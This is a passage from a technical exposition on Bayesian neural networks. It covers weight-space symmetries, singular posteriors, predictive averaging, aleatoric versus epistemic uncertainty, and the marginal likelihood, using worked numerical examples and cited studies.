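exchanging two hidden units, along with all their weights, only reorders the sum. Flipping the signs of u_j, a_j and v_j together also leaves the unit's contribution unchanged, as in the nine-setting example. Ten units have 10! orderings and 2^10 combinations of signs, which makes 1,024 × 3,628,800, or about 3.7 billion, weight settings that compute the same function. This assumes a generic solution, in which no two units are identical up to sign and none is idle. The count multiplies across layers, so two hidden layers of ten units have about 1.4 × 10^19 copies. For a single layer of 128 tanh units, Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, put the number at 1.31 × 10^254.

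All the copies have the same likelihood. They also have the same posterior density if the exchange doesn't change the prior, as with independent Gaussians of equal variance within each layer. A prior that gives successive hidden units smaller and smaller variances, like the one Carter and Sell use, gives reordered copies different posterior densities, but sign-flipped copies still have the same density.

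### Flat directions

ReLU units have a continuous scaling symmetry rather than a sign symmetry. Since ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for any positive α, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and divide its outgoing weights by α without changing the function. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, illustrate this with the network f(x) = c ReLU(ax), where a and c are positive. For positive inputs the output is acx, so the likelihood is constant along every curve on which ac is fixed.

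The prior does vary along the curve. With standard normal priors, it is proportional to exp(−(a² + c²)/2). When the product ac is 1, the prior density is highest at a = c = 1. It is 0.32 times as high at a = 2 and c = 0.5, and lower by a factor of about 2 × 10^21 at a = 10 and c = 0.1. The posterior is therefore a curved ridge that is highest where the incoming and outgoing weights are equal.

More data does not shorten this ridge. If the true product is 1, a large data set determines ac almost exactly, but the 95 per cent interval for a still runs from about 0.44 to 2.3 even in the limit of infinitely many examples, because only the prior limits a. With a flat prior on both weights, the integral along the ridge would be infinite, so the posterior would not exist.

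Training with weight decay should in principle reach the balanced point. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, proved that each network has exactly one rescaling with the smallest penalty. They then checked small image classifiers with 392 weights, trained with weight decay, and found that none had reached it. Such networks are therefore not exact MAP estimates, because a rescaled version of each has the same likelihood and a higher prior density.

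When a network has spare units, some changes to the weights leave both the likelihood and the prior density unchanged. Suppose one ReLU unit has input and output weights of 1, and an idle unit has both weights at 0. We can replace them with one unit whose weights are both 0.8 and another whose weights are both 0.6. The products add up to 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so the function is the same, and the squared weights still add up to 2, so the Gaussian prior density is the same. Any two nonnegative values whose squares add up to 1 would also work. Moving gradually from (1, 0) to (0, 1) therefore swaps the two units without changing the posterior density, so some copies of a peak that differ only in the order of the units are connected rather than separate.

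Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, extend this idea to ReLU networks and use it to explain why posteriors look less fragmented in networks with more units than the task requires. They also analyze a linear network with one input and M hidden units, where each unit's two weights are multiplied and the products must sum to a slope of 1. The covariance between a unit's two weights is 1/M, and the variance of each weight approaches its prior variance as M grows. With 100 units and a standard normal prior, each weight has a variance of about 1 and a covariance of 0.01 with its partner. Plots of the individual weights would look as if the network had learned nothing, even though the data had fixed its function exactly.

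### Peaks that compute different functions

Symmetries do not account for all the peaks. Laurent and colleagues trained 1,000 ResNet-18 classifiers separately on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and measured how much pairs disagreed on test images. Every pair disagreed by nearly the same amount, and the researchers found no sign that any two networks had learned the same function.

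A Gaussian approximation around one trained network classified 70.7 per cent of the test images correctly, while the average over such approximations around ten networks reached 75.2 per cent. The ten networks were therefore not copies of one solution, because averaging copies would not have improved accuracy.

This evidence is limited because networks from ordinary training are not draws from the posterior. Laurent and colleagues use the 1,000 networks to approximate the posterior, but their results show where training ends up. Calling these solutions "peaks" may also exaggerate how isolated they are. In 2018 Timur Garipov and colleagues, and separately Felix Draxler and colleagues, found curved paths of low loss between independently trained networks, so the different functions could lie along one long, winding region of high posterior density.

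### Why the posterior does not become Gaussian

In many statistical models, these complications disappear with enough data. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior of a regular model approaches a Gaussian centred close to the true parameters, with covariance I⁻¹/n. Here I is the Fisher information matrix, the average curvature of minus the log-likelihood per example at the true parameters. In the one-weight network with every input at 1, I is 1/σ² = 4, so the Gaussian has standard deviation 1/√(4n), which the exact formula approaches as n grows.

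Among other conditions, a regular model must have only one parameter setting that gives the true distribution, and its Fisher information matrix I must be invertible. Copies of a parameter setting that give the same distribution violate the first condition, but not very seriously. If each copy is otherwise well behaved, the posterior approaches a mixture of identical Gaussians, so it is enough to analyze one copy.

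Flat directions are a worse problem for a Gaussian approximation. For c ReLU(ax) with positive inputs, the entries of I are proportional to c², ac, ac and a², so its determinant is proportional to c²a² − (ac)² = 0 and I⁻¹ does not exist. The curvature is zero along the ridge, so a Gaussian based on the data alone would be infinitely wide in that direction. Adding the prior's curvature makes the matrix invertible, so a Gaussian can still be fitted, but Pal and Rai point out that the usual large-sample theory no longer justifies it.

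Fixing the scale of each ReLU unit would not solve the problem, which also occurs in networks without ReLU units. For example, if the model is f(x) = v tanh(ux) and the true function is 0, the weights are correct whenever u = 0 or v = 0, whatever the value of the other weight. These settings form a cross, and as n grows, the posterior gathers around the cross instead of a point. Any network with more units than the true function needs has sets of this kind, and statisticians call such models singular.

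The region near the cross is also far larger than the region near a single point. If we approximate tanh(ux) by ux, the output is uvx. In the square where u and v lie between −1 and 1, the settings with |uv| below 0.01 fill 5.6 per cent of the area. In a regular model with two weights, the settings within 0.01 of the correct point fill 0.008 per cent, about 700 times less. More generally, the volume of settings whose average loss is within ε of the best shrinks like ε^(k/2) in a regular model with k weights, and like ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) in a singular model. For the cross, λ = 1/2 and m = 2, whereas a regular model with two weights has an exponent of 1.

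Sumio Watanabe built a general theory of singular models around two numbers, the log canonical threshold λ and its multiplicity m. They replace the number of weights in large-sample formulas for the marginal likelihood. For prediction, this means that simple functions, which leave many units unused, have more weight settings near them than the number of weights would suggest.

### Concentration on the true function

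A posterior can spread over a large part of weight space and still put almost all its probability on functions close to the true one, because two weight settings on the same ridge can be far apart and still define the same function.

Kong and Kim (2024), in *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors*, proved such a result for the Gaussian priors that practitioners actually use. Earlier theorems required priors that set many weights exactly to zero, very heavy-tailed priors, or uniform priors over a range that widens with n. Suppose that the true function of d inputs is bounded and has smoothness β, which roughly counts how many derivatives it has, and that the noise is Gaussian. Then the posterior probability of functions much further from the truth than

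ε_n = n^(−β/(2β + d)) · (log n)^γ, with γ > 2

goes to zero as n grows. Apart from the logarithmic factor, no method can improve on this rate for all functions of that smoothness.

The proof requires a prior that puts enough probability near some network that approximates the truth well. A Gaussian prior gives very little probability to huge weights, but earlier constructions of dense approximating networks used weights that grew without limit. Kong and Kim found a construction with bounded weights. Among other tools, they use the rescaling symmetry to shift size from a layer with large weights to the others without changing the function.

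The rate can be very slow. With smoothness β = 2, halving the error takes about 6 times as many examples for one input and 128 times as many for ten, ignoring the logarithm. The theorem gives a faster rate if the true function is built up in stages from functions of only a few variables each. With three variables each and the same smoothness, halving the error takes about 11 times as many examples. This is a plausible assumption for images, where edges combine into shapes and shapes into objects.

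The theorem also requires the network's depth to grow like log n, its width to grow like n^(d/(2(2β + d))), and its output to be cut off at a known bound. The number of weights then grows more slowly than n, so the theorem does not cover the common case of a network with many more weights than examples. Choosing the width also requires knowing β. Kong and Kim can avoid this by putting a prior on the width r proportional to exp(−(log n)^5 r²), but this prior is extreme at realistic sample sizes, so the guarantee about the limit is a poor guide to choosing a network. With 1,000 examples, the prior log probability of a width of 2 is about 47,000 lower than that of a width of 1, or 47 per example.

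Concentration also does not guarantee that the posterior's spread matches its actual error, which matters more for a method meant to express uncertainty. A posterior could approach the truth at the best possible rate and still be overconfident at every sample size n. Kong and Kim say that nobody has yet proved that the spread matches the error for Bayesian neural networks.

### When symmetries affect predictions

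The copies don't affect predictions made with the exact posterior. Wiese and colleagues divide the weight space of a tanh network into regions that each contain one copy of every function, apart from a few ambiguous weight settings. All the regions have the same posterior probability, so averaging over one gives the same predictions as averaging over all 3.7 billion. A sampler can therefore stay in one region without changing the predictions, provided it finds the different functions there.

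Rescaling symmetries require more care, and Wiese and colleagues exclude ReLU networks from their result. Keeping only the balanced point of each ridge would change the prior over functions, and therefore the predictions, because the probability of a function depends on the whole ridge. For example, in the network c ReLU(ax) with standard normal priors, a slope of 0.1 has about 21 times the prior density of a slope of 2. Using only the prior density at the balanced settings would give a ratio of 6.7.

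Even the copies can affect an approximate posterior. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with two weights, ReLU(w1x) + ReLU(w2x), trained on data from α|x|. The posterior has peaks at (α, −α) and (−α, α). A single Gaussian fitted to both can be centred between them, around (0, 0), where the network outputs zero everywhere.

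As a remedy, Gelberg and colleagues replace the fitted distribution with its average over all reorderings of the units. Averaging after fitting leaves the predictions unchanged, because each reordered network computes the same function, so the averaged distribution must be fitted from the start to improve them. On handwritten digits, this raised accuracy from 95.43 to 95.55 per cent with 30 hidden units, and by 0.03 percentage points with five. The effect is probably real, but it is too small for the reordering symmetry to explain much of the poor performance of such approximations.

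The scale of the weights can matter more. Pal and Rai randomly rescaled the units of one trained ReLU network in 20 ways that left its outputs unchanged. Gaussian approximations fitted to these 20 versions gave class probabilities that differed by up to 0.26. Rescaling every unit to a standard balance before fitting removed the differences. In an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this step also cut the calibration error from 0.248 to 0.130, while accuracy stayed at 77 per cent. It did not help ResNets, whose trained weights were already close to balanced.

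Symmetries also interfere with combining the weights of separately fitted posteriors. In *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, Ryum and Kang (2026) fitted an independent Gaussian to every weight of a ResNet-20, repeated this from different starting points, and averaged the means and standard deviations of pairs of fits. Simone Rossi and colleagues had earlier found that such averages predict well after reordering one network's units to match the other's. Ryum and Kang skipped the matching and made the networks up to 32 times wider.

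In the widest networks, the single network at the averaged means was fairly accurate, but the averaged predictions of networks sampled around it were much less so. Averaging two unmatched sets of weights cut the squared size of each layer's signal to about a quarter but left the random variation in the weights unchanged, so the noise was about four times as large relative to the signal. Halving the standard deviations at the midpoint restored most of the lost accuracy in these networks without reordering any units.

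## Predictions averaged over the posterior

The posterior gives a density for every weight setting, but a user of the network wants probabilities for the output y at a new input x. The sum rule of probability supplies them by adding up every way in which y could occur, one for each weight setting:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y, w | x, D) dw

By the product rule, the term inside the integral equals p(y | x, w, D) · p(w | x, D). Two independence assumptions simplify this product. The main one is that the training data hold no further information about y for someone who already knows w and x, so p(y | x, w, D) = p(y | x, w). This would be false for a sensor whose error drifts slowly, because the latest errors would help to predict the next one even for someone who knew the function exactly. The other assumption is that an input without its output carries no information about the weights, so p(w | x,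 D) = p(w | D). Together they give the average over the posterior from the first section, known as the predictive integral:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw

For most networks this integral has no formula, but it is an average, and a sample can estimate an average. Given M weight settings w_1, …, w_M drawn from the posterior, the Monte Carlo estimate is

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σ_m p(y | x, w_m)

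With M independent draws, the typical error of the average is the standard deviation of the individual probabilities divided by √M. If the probability of a class varies between weight settings with a standard deviation of 0.3, ten draws give an error of about 0.09 and a thousand give about 0.009. The formula doesn't include the number of weights, so given draws from the posterior, the average is no harder to estimate for a huge network than for a tiny one, but getting those draws is hard.

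### Confident networks with a moderate average

Suppose three networks drawn from the posterior for a two-class problem give class A probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.10. Their average is 0.68. Each network gives one class a probability of at least 0.90, but for the third that class is B, so the averaged prediction is much less certain than any of the three.

The integral averages probabilities, so softmax comes before averaging. Averaging the raw outputs of these three networks and then applying softmax would give a different result, 0.86.

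The logarithmic score measures the benefit of averaging. If the true class is A, the averaged prediction scores log 0.68 = −0.39, while the three networks score −0.79 on average. If the true class is B, the scores are −1.14 and −2.57. Because the logarithm is concave, the averaged prediction can never score worse than the mean score of its members. It can easily score worse than the best member, but we don't know beforehand which member will be best.

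### Single settings, averaged weights and combined models

The simplest alternative to averaging over the posterior is to plug in one weight setting, such as the MAP estimate. In the one-weight network f(x) = wx with a single observation, the posterior has mean 0.64 and variance 0.2, and the noise variance is 0.25. At x = 10, plugging in w = 0.64 gives a Gaussian prediction with mean 6.4 and standard deviation 0.5. The predictive integral gives the same mean, but the variance is 0.25 + 10² × 0.2 = 20.25, so the standard deviation is 4.5. An outcome of 11 is about nine standard deviations from the mean under the plug-in prediction and about one under the averaged prediction.

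Averaging the weights and running the network once gives the right mean here because the output is linear in w. In the nine-setting network, the same method gave zero everywhere. In general, averaged weights can safely replace the mean prediction only if the posterior is narrow enough that the output is nearly linear across it, and even then they don't give the spread of the predictions.

Bayesian averaging assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data, and the weights in the average express uncertainty about which one. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, therefore calls it "soft model selection" and argues that it should not be thought of as a committee that pools the strengths of many models. The paper replies to Pedro Domingos, who had compared Bayesian averaging with other ways of combining classifiers, found that it did worst, and suggested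 that the method might be flawed.

The example in that note has three overlapping circles. A point belongs to the class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them, and under each of the three hypotheses the class is the inside of one particular circle. An equal vote of the three classifies every point correctly. Bayesian averaging starts near the equal vote but moves towards the circle that fits slightly better than the others, so its accuracy falls as the data grow. The weights can shift quickly. If two hypotheses both have an assumed error rate of 20 per cent, each extra mistake by one of them divides its posterior odds against the other by four, so ten extra mistakes divide the odds by about a million, however large the data set is.

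The remedy is to add the combinations to the hypotheses and apply Bayes' rule to the larger set, which in the circle problem gives the equal vote again. A wide neural network can already represent many such combinations. For example, one network with 100 hidden units can compute the sum of two regression networks with 50 hidden units each. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't eliminate it. If no weight setting describes the data-generating process, the posterior can still concentrate on one inadequate function when a mixture of several would predict better.

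### The posterior over functions and joint predictions

Since p(y | x, w) depends on w only through the output f_w(x), the average over weights is an average over functions. The posterior over weights induces a posterior over functions, just as the prior over weights induces a prior over functions.

Predicting one output requires only the distribution of a single value, f(x). Predicting two requires knowing how the values at both inputs vary together:

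p(y, y′ | x, x′, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(y′ | x′, w) · p(w | D) dw

The two outputs are independent for any fixed w, but they are usually dependent after averaging over the posterior, because both depend on the same unknown w. In the nine-setting example, every function has opposite values at x = 2 and x = −2, so the two values add up to zero. The sum of two new observations at these inputs therefore varies only because of noise, with a variance of 0.5. Treating the two separate predictions as independent would give a variance of almost 1.

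*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows the loss of information more clearly with a coin example. One forecaster is sure that a coin lands heads with probability 2/3. Another gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin always lands heads and 1/3 that it always lands tails. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on a single toss, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it 1 in 3. After one tail, the first still gives the next tail a probability of 1/3, while the second is certain of it. A system that updates its predictions as data arrive therefore needs joint predictions even if its users score it on one output at a time. Wen and colleagues prove a version of this for systems that learn incrementally.

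Joint predictions also matter when one decision depends on several outcomes. Wen and colleagues imagine a service that recommends two films to a user who belongs to one of two equally likely types. The table gives the probability that the user enjoys each film.

| User | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Second type | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
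| Average over types | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Films 3 and 4 are the best choices when judged one at a time, but a user of either type has a 13.5 per cent chance of disliking both. Films 1 and 2 have lower averages, yet almost every user will enjoy one of them.

Wen and colleagues also bound the expected reward lost by acting on an approximate joint prediction. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the expected KL divergence from the exact joint predictive distribution to the approximate one is d, the loss is at most √(2d). A divergence of 0.005 therefore limits the loss to 0.1. This loss is relative to acting on the exact posterior under the chosen prior, so the bound does not cover losses caused by a bad prior. On artificial test problems, *The Neural Testbed* (2021) found clear differences between popular methods once it scored their joint predictions for ten inputs. Most benchmarks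 still score each input separately.

### From a prediction to a decision

A predictive distribution doesn't by itself recommend an action. For that, one needs a loss function L(a, y), which states how bad action a is if the outcome is y. The best action has the lowest expected loss:

a* = the action a that minimises Σ_y L(a, y) · p(y | x, D)

Suppose class A in the three-network example is a mild illness and the treatment is a risky operation. Operating on a healthy patient has a loss of 10, leaving a sick patient untreated has a loss of 1, and a correct decision has no loss. With an averaged probability of illness of 0.68, operating has an expected loss of 0.32 × 10 = 3.2, compared with 0.68 for waiting, so the patient should wait. Operating has the lower expected loss only if the probability of illness is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Two of the three networks give a probability above this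 threshold, so a majority vote would lead to the wrong decision under these losses.

Choosing a loss function also fixes the measure of uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, revive a result from decision theory that measures uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action. Under squared error, the best point prediction is the mean, and its expected loss is the variance. If the prediction is a distribution and the loss is the negative log of the probability it gives to the outcome, the best prediction is p(y | x, D) itself, and its expected loss is the entropy of that distribution.

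### Two kinds of uncertainty

A forecaster may be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, or may estimate it at 20 per cent from very little data. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) use this contrast to introduce aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. The source of the uncertainty matters to someone who could collect more data before deciding, though they concede that it may not matter to someone who has to decide at once.

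For a numerical output, the law of total variance separates the two. If a network with weights w predicts a mean f_w(x) and a noise variance σ_w²(x), then

Var[y | x, D] = E_w[σ_w²(x)] + Var_w[f_w(x)]

The average noise variance is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the predicted means is the epistemic part. In the nine-setting example at x = 2, the aleatoric part is 0.25 and the epistemic part is about 0.23. Before the one observation, the epistemic part was 0.41 and the aleatoric part was the same.

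For a class label, the usual measure is entropy, H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for two equally likely ones. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into

H[ E_w p(y | x, w) ] = E_w H[ p(y | x, w) ] + I(y; w)

The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The epistemic part is the mutual information I(y; w), the expected number of bits that seeing the label would reveal about the weights. It also equals the average KL divergence of the individual predictions from their mean.

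| Predictions for class A | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.99, 0.95 and 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

The first two rows have the same averaged prediction, so no score based on that prediction can tell them apart. But the networks in the first row agree that the outcome is a toss-up, while those in the second disagree about a case that each considers fairly clear. (The last row doesn't quite add up because of rounding.)

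In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) interpret both epistemic measures as expected regret. Regret is the extra loss of a predictor compared with one that knows the true function. For an exact Bayesian predictor, the variance of the means is the expected regret under squared error, and mutual information is the expected regret under logarithmic loss.

### Objections to the split

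Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information is a poor measure of ignorance. If a learner knows nothing about the probability θ of a positive label and spreads its belief evenly from 0 to 1, the formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 of epistemic, though one would expect nearly all of the uncertainty to be epistemic. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit for a learner who is certain that θ is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, and who surely knows more. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information instead measures conflict between hypotheses. Mutual information also depends on where the belief lies. It is 0.04 bits for a belief spread evenly over θ from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.07 bits for an equally wide belief from 0 to 0.4.

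These numbers are less strange if interpreted as regret. Learning the true θ would reduce the ignorant learner's loss by only 0.28 bits per prediction on average, because many possible values of θ leave the label hard to predict. If θ is known to be either 0 or 1, learning which it is would remove all doubt about the label. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defends mutual information on similar grounds, as a measure of how much the uncertainty of a prediction could fall with more data. This seems a good answer for anyone who wants to know how much ignorance worsens predictions, although it abandons the idea that the measure should be largest when the learner knows least.

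The objection to the aleatoric part is harder to answer. The true randomness of the labels does not depend on how many examples a learner has seen, but the estimate is an average over the posterior, so it changes when the posterior does. For example, a uniform distribution over θ gives an estimate of 0.72 bits, although the true value could be anything from 0 to 1. Wimmer and colleagues found that in most cases the estimates from image classifiers started high and fell as the training set grew from 1 to 100 per cent of the data.

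In one experiment, two approximations to the posterior were trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested on shapes closer and closer to a square. A deep ensemble (several networks trained separately) attributed the growing uncertainty mainly to randomness, as the researchers had expected. A Laplace approximation (a Gaussian around one trained network) attributed most of it to ignorance. Both results are defensible, because near-squares are ambiguous and the training set contained none. The split between randomness and ignorance therefore depends heavily on the approximation, even for a very simple task.

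Bickford Smith and colleagues complain more broadly that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different quantities. "Aleatoric uncertainty" has meant the spread of the training data, the spread of the test data, the entropy that would remain after infinite data, and the average entropy in the formula above. These can coincide in special cases but generally differ. Bickford Smith and colleagues also argue that the formula's two terms are only estimates of what more data would do, and that the estimates can be far off. The learner with a uniform belief expects unlimited data to remove 0.28 bits, an average over all the values of θ it considers possible. The data will remove nothing if the true θ is 0.5, and the whole bit if it is 1.

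Mutual information works well for active learning, in which a program chooses the examples for people to label, even though it is an unreliable estimate of the long-run reduction. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that it often beats total entropy at this task, even where total entropy estimates the long-run reduction better. They suggest that mutual information comes closer to the information about the weights that the next label will provide, which is what matters when choosing the next example. In their simple test models, mutual information estimated this short-run quantity more accurately than it estimated the long-run reduction.

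One proposal is to replace the split with the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by a stated loss, from collecting a stated amount of new data in a stated way. This is more precise, but it requires simulating the new data and the retraining, and that simulation again relies on the model's own predictions.

Which uncertainty is irreducible also depends on the inputs. Measuring more features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out. If half of all patients of a given age have a disease, age alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty however many patients one studies. A blood test that splits them into groups with risks of 5 and 95 per cent lowers it to 0.29 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describe the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a modelling convention rather than a property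 of the data. The division is relative to the inputs and the set of possible functions, but it is not arbitrary, because once those are fixed one can still meaningfully ask whether more examples would help.

Kajetan Schweighofer and colleagues keep the split but change the measure, using KL divergence to compare the predictions of every pair of networks instead of comparing each network's prediction with the average. Gillis and Trappenberg note that this makes the measure more sensitive to disagreement but also unstable, because a single network that gives a class almost no probability can dominate the result. A bounded divergence fixes the instability but is somewhat less sensitive to disagreement.

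### Epistemic uncertainty in larger networks

Kirsch reports a different problem, which is that measured epistemic uncertainty shrinks as models grow. The clearest case is an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose half of all trained networks give an image a probability of 0.9 and half give 0.1. If the members are single networks, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If each member is instead the average of 12 randomly grouped networks, the members' probabilities all lie fairly close to 0.5, and the mutual information falls to about 0.04 bits. The networks still disagree, but the disagreement is now inside the groups, where the formula counts it as aleatoric. Kirsch observed this drop by regrouping 24 image classifiers into fewer, larger ensembles.

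Kirsch suspects that a wide network behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones whose disagreements average out before they reach the output. In ensembles of ten networks that classify digits, widening the networks lowered the mutual information while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then used learned masks to pick out ten different subnetworks from one wide network, and they disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks. This fits the hypothesis but, as Kirsch acknowledges, doesn't prove it.

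These experiments used ensembles of trained networks, and the exact posterior may behave differently. In the infinitely wide ReLU network described earlier, the standard deviation of the function at the second input was still 0.61 after one observation. If ensembles of very wide networks barely disagree far from the data, it is more likely because separate training runs are a poor substitute for posterior samples than because the data determine the function there.

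### Whether the two parts can be separated in practice

A method that separates the two kinds of uncertainty should at least rank the inputs differently for each kind. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They applied the entropy formula to twelve methods, and for every method the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99, so the two estimates carried nearly the same information.

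Paplhám and colleagues reply that a high correlation can be correct, because a network may make most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous images. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated this argument and estimated that the data themselves accounted for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a pair of estimates, produced by separate methods, with a correlation of only 0.15. They used an ordinary classifier to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, and the distance of an image's internal features from those of the training images to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

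Neither side could check the estimates against the true values, because the true values are unknown for real data. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the inputs of 13 real data sets and generated the outputs from a known prior over functions and known noise. They could then compute the correct posterior and compare 17 methods with it. The rank correlation between a method's estimates and the true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. Two methods based on Gaussian processes did best on both.

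The true aleatoric uncertainty and the true posterior variance had a correlation of 0.42, which supports Paplhám and colleagues. The table shows how far the estimates from five neural-network methods exceeded the true correlation under two definitions of epistemic uncertainty.

| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | Excess, posterior variance | Excess, posterior variance plus bias |
|---|---|---|---|
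| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.40 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Dropout (units switched off at random) | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| SWAG (Gaussian fitted to weights visited in training) | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.34 |
| Evidential network (one network that outputs both parts) | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |

By the first definition, the two kinds of uncertainty were no more mixed in the estimates from deep ensembles and the Laplace approximation than in the true values. This result is much better than the one on ImageNet, but the tasks were also much easier, with small networks doing regression on tabular data. The difference may be due to the setting as much as to the better measure.

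The second definition adds the squared gap between a method's prediction and the mean of the correct posterior. All 17 methods tracked this total less well than they tracked the variance alone, because the spread of a posterior measures only the disagreement among the functions it includes. A misspecified network can therefore be wrong with almost no epistemic uncertainty. For example, the nine-setting network cannot compute any function that rises above 1. If the true value at x = 2 were 3, repeated observations there would concentrate the posterior on tanh(x) and the epistemic variance would fall towards zero, but the prediction would still be wrong by about 2.

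Poor approximation of the posterior probably explains part of the mixing. In a small classification problem in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo distinguished overlap between the classes from lack of data more cleanly than ensembles did. Such sampling takes a great deal of computation for large networks, and one alternative is to produce the two estimates separately instead of deriving both from one distribution. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one set of parameters to predict avoidable error and another to predict disagreement between human annotators. This greatly reduced the correlation between the estimates on five benchmarks without hurting the predictions. But a low correlation is weak evidence of accuracy, because Wizgall and colleagues found that the least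 correlated estimates were not always the most accurate.

How much it matters to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty depends on the decision. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule for a classifier that may abstain is to do so when (1 − λ) × aleatoric + λ × epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold, with λ between ½ and 1. If the aim is only to avoid errors, λ is ½ and the rule uses total uncertainty. If the aim is to avoid only the errors that a better-informed model would not make, λ is 1 and the rule uses only epistemic uncertainty. Most tests of abstention use total uncertainty, and in those tests a distribution over networks has a modest benefit. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found in *probly* that, on ImageNet, a single conventional network was highly competitive with methods designed to represent both kinds of uncertainty.

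## The marginal likelihood and the choice between models

Every posterior so far has depended on choices made beforehand, such as the architecture, the width of the prior and the noise level. The marginal likelihood gives a way to compare these choices. If M is a model, meaning one complete set of them, then

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | w, M) · p(w | M) dw

The marginal likelihood is the normalising constant of Bayes' rule, and also the probability (or density) that the model assigned to the observed outputs in advance. If two models are equally plausible beforehand, the ratio of their marginal likelihoods equals the posterior odds between them.

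In the nine-setting example, the marginal likelihood is the column sum 0.378 times the noise constant 0.798, or 0.30. A second model that excludes zero weights has only four settings and a marginal likelihood of 0.40, so the single observation favours the second model by 4 to 3.

### The Occam factor

Suppose f(x) = wx, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and we observe y = 2 at x = 1. If the prior on w is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the prior predictive distribution of y at x = 1 is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s² + 1. The marginal likelihood is the density of that distribution at y = 2.

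| Prior standard deviation | Best weight (MAP) | Likelihood at best weight | Occam factor | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.056 | 0.976 | 0.055 |
| √3 | 1.50 | 0.352 | 0.344 | 0.121 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 0.399 | 0.098 | 0.039 |

The narrow prior keeps the weight near zero and fits badly. The wide prior fits almost perfectly, but it spreads density over outcomes such as −15 or 20, which leaves less at the observed value of 2. The marginal likelihood is highest when s² + 1 equals y², which gives s = √3.

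The Occam factor is the marginal likelihood divided by the likelihood at the MAP estimate ŵ. For one weight with a Gaussian posterior, it equals (τ/s) · exp(−ŵ²/2s²), where s and τ are the prior and posterior standard deviations. With s = 10, the posterior is about a tenth as wide as the prior, so the factor is about a tenth. It is named after Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Fortuin (2026), in *Occam's Razor in Bayesian Inference*, describes simplicity in this sense as "surviving prior volume after updating".

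For a network with k weights, MacKay approximated the integral by fitting a Gaussian at the MAP estimate (Laplace's method):

log p(D | M) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) + [ log p(ŵ) + (k/2) log 2π − ½ log det H ]

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy U at ŵ. The first term measures the best fit, and the bracket is the logarithm of the Occam factor. The estimate is exact in the table because the energy there is quadratic.

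### MacKay's evidence procedure

Minimising the training loss cannot set the strength of the weight decay. The fit always improves as s grows, so the best penalty would be none at all. The usual remedy is to train one network for each candidate value and compare them on a validation set (examples kept out of training for this purpose). MacKay instead chose s and the noise level σ by maximising the estimate above, which needs only the training data. At the maximum, the following equations hold:

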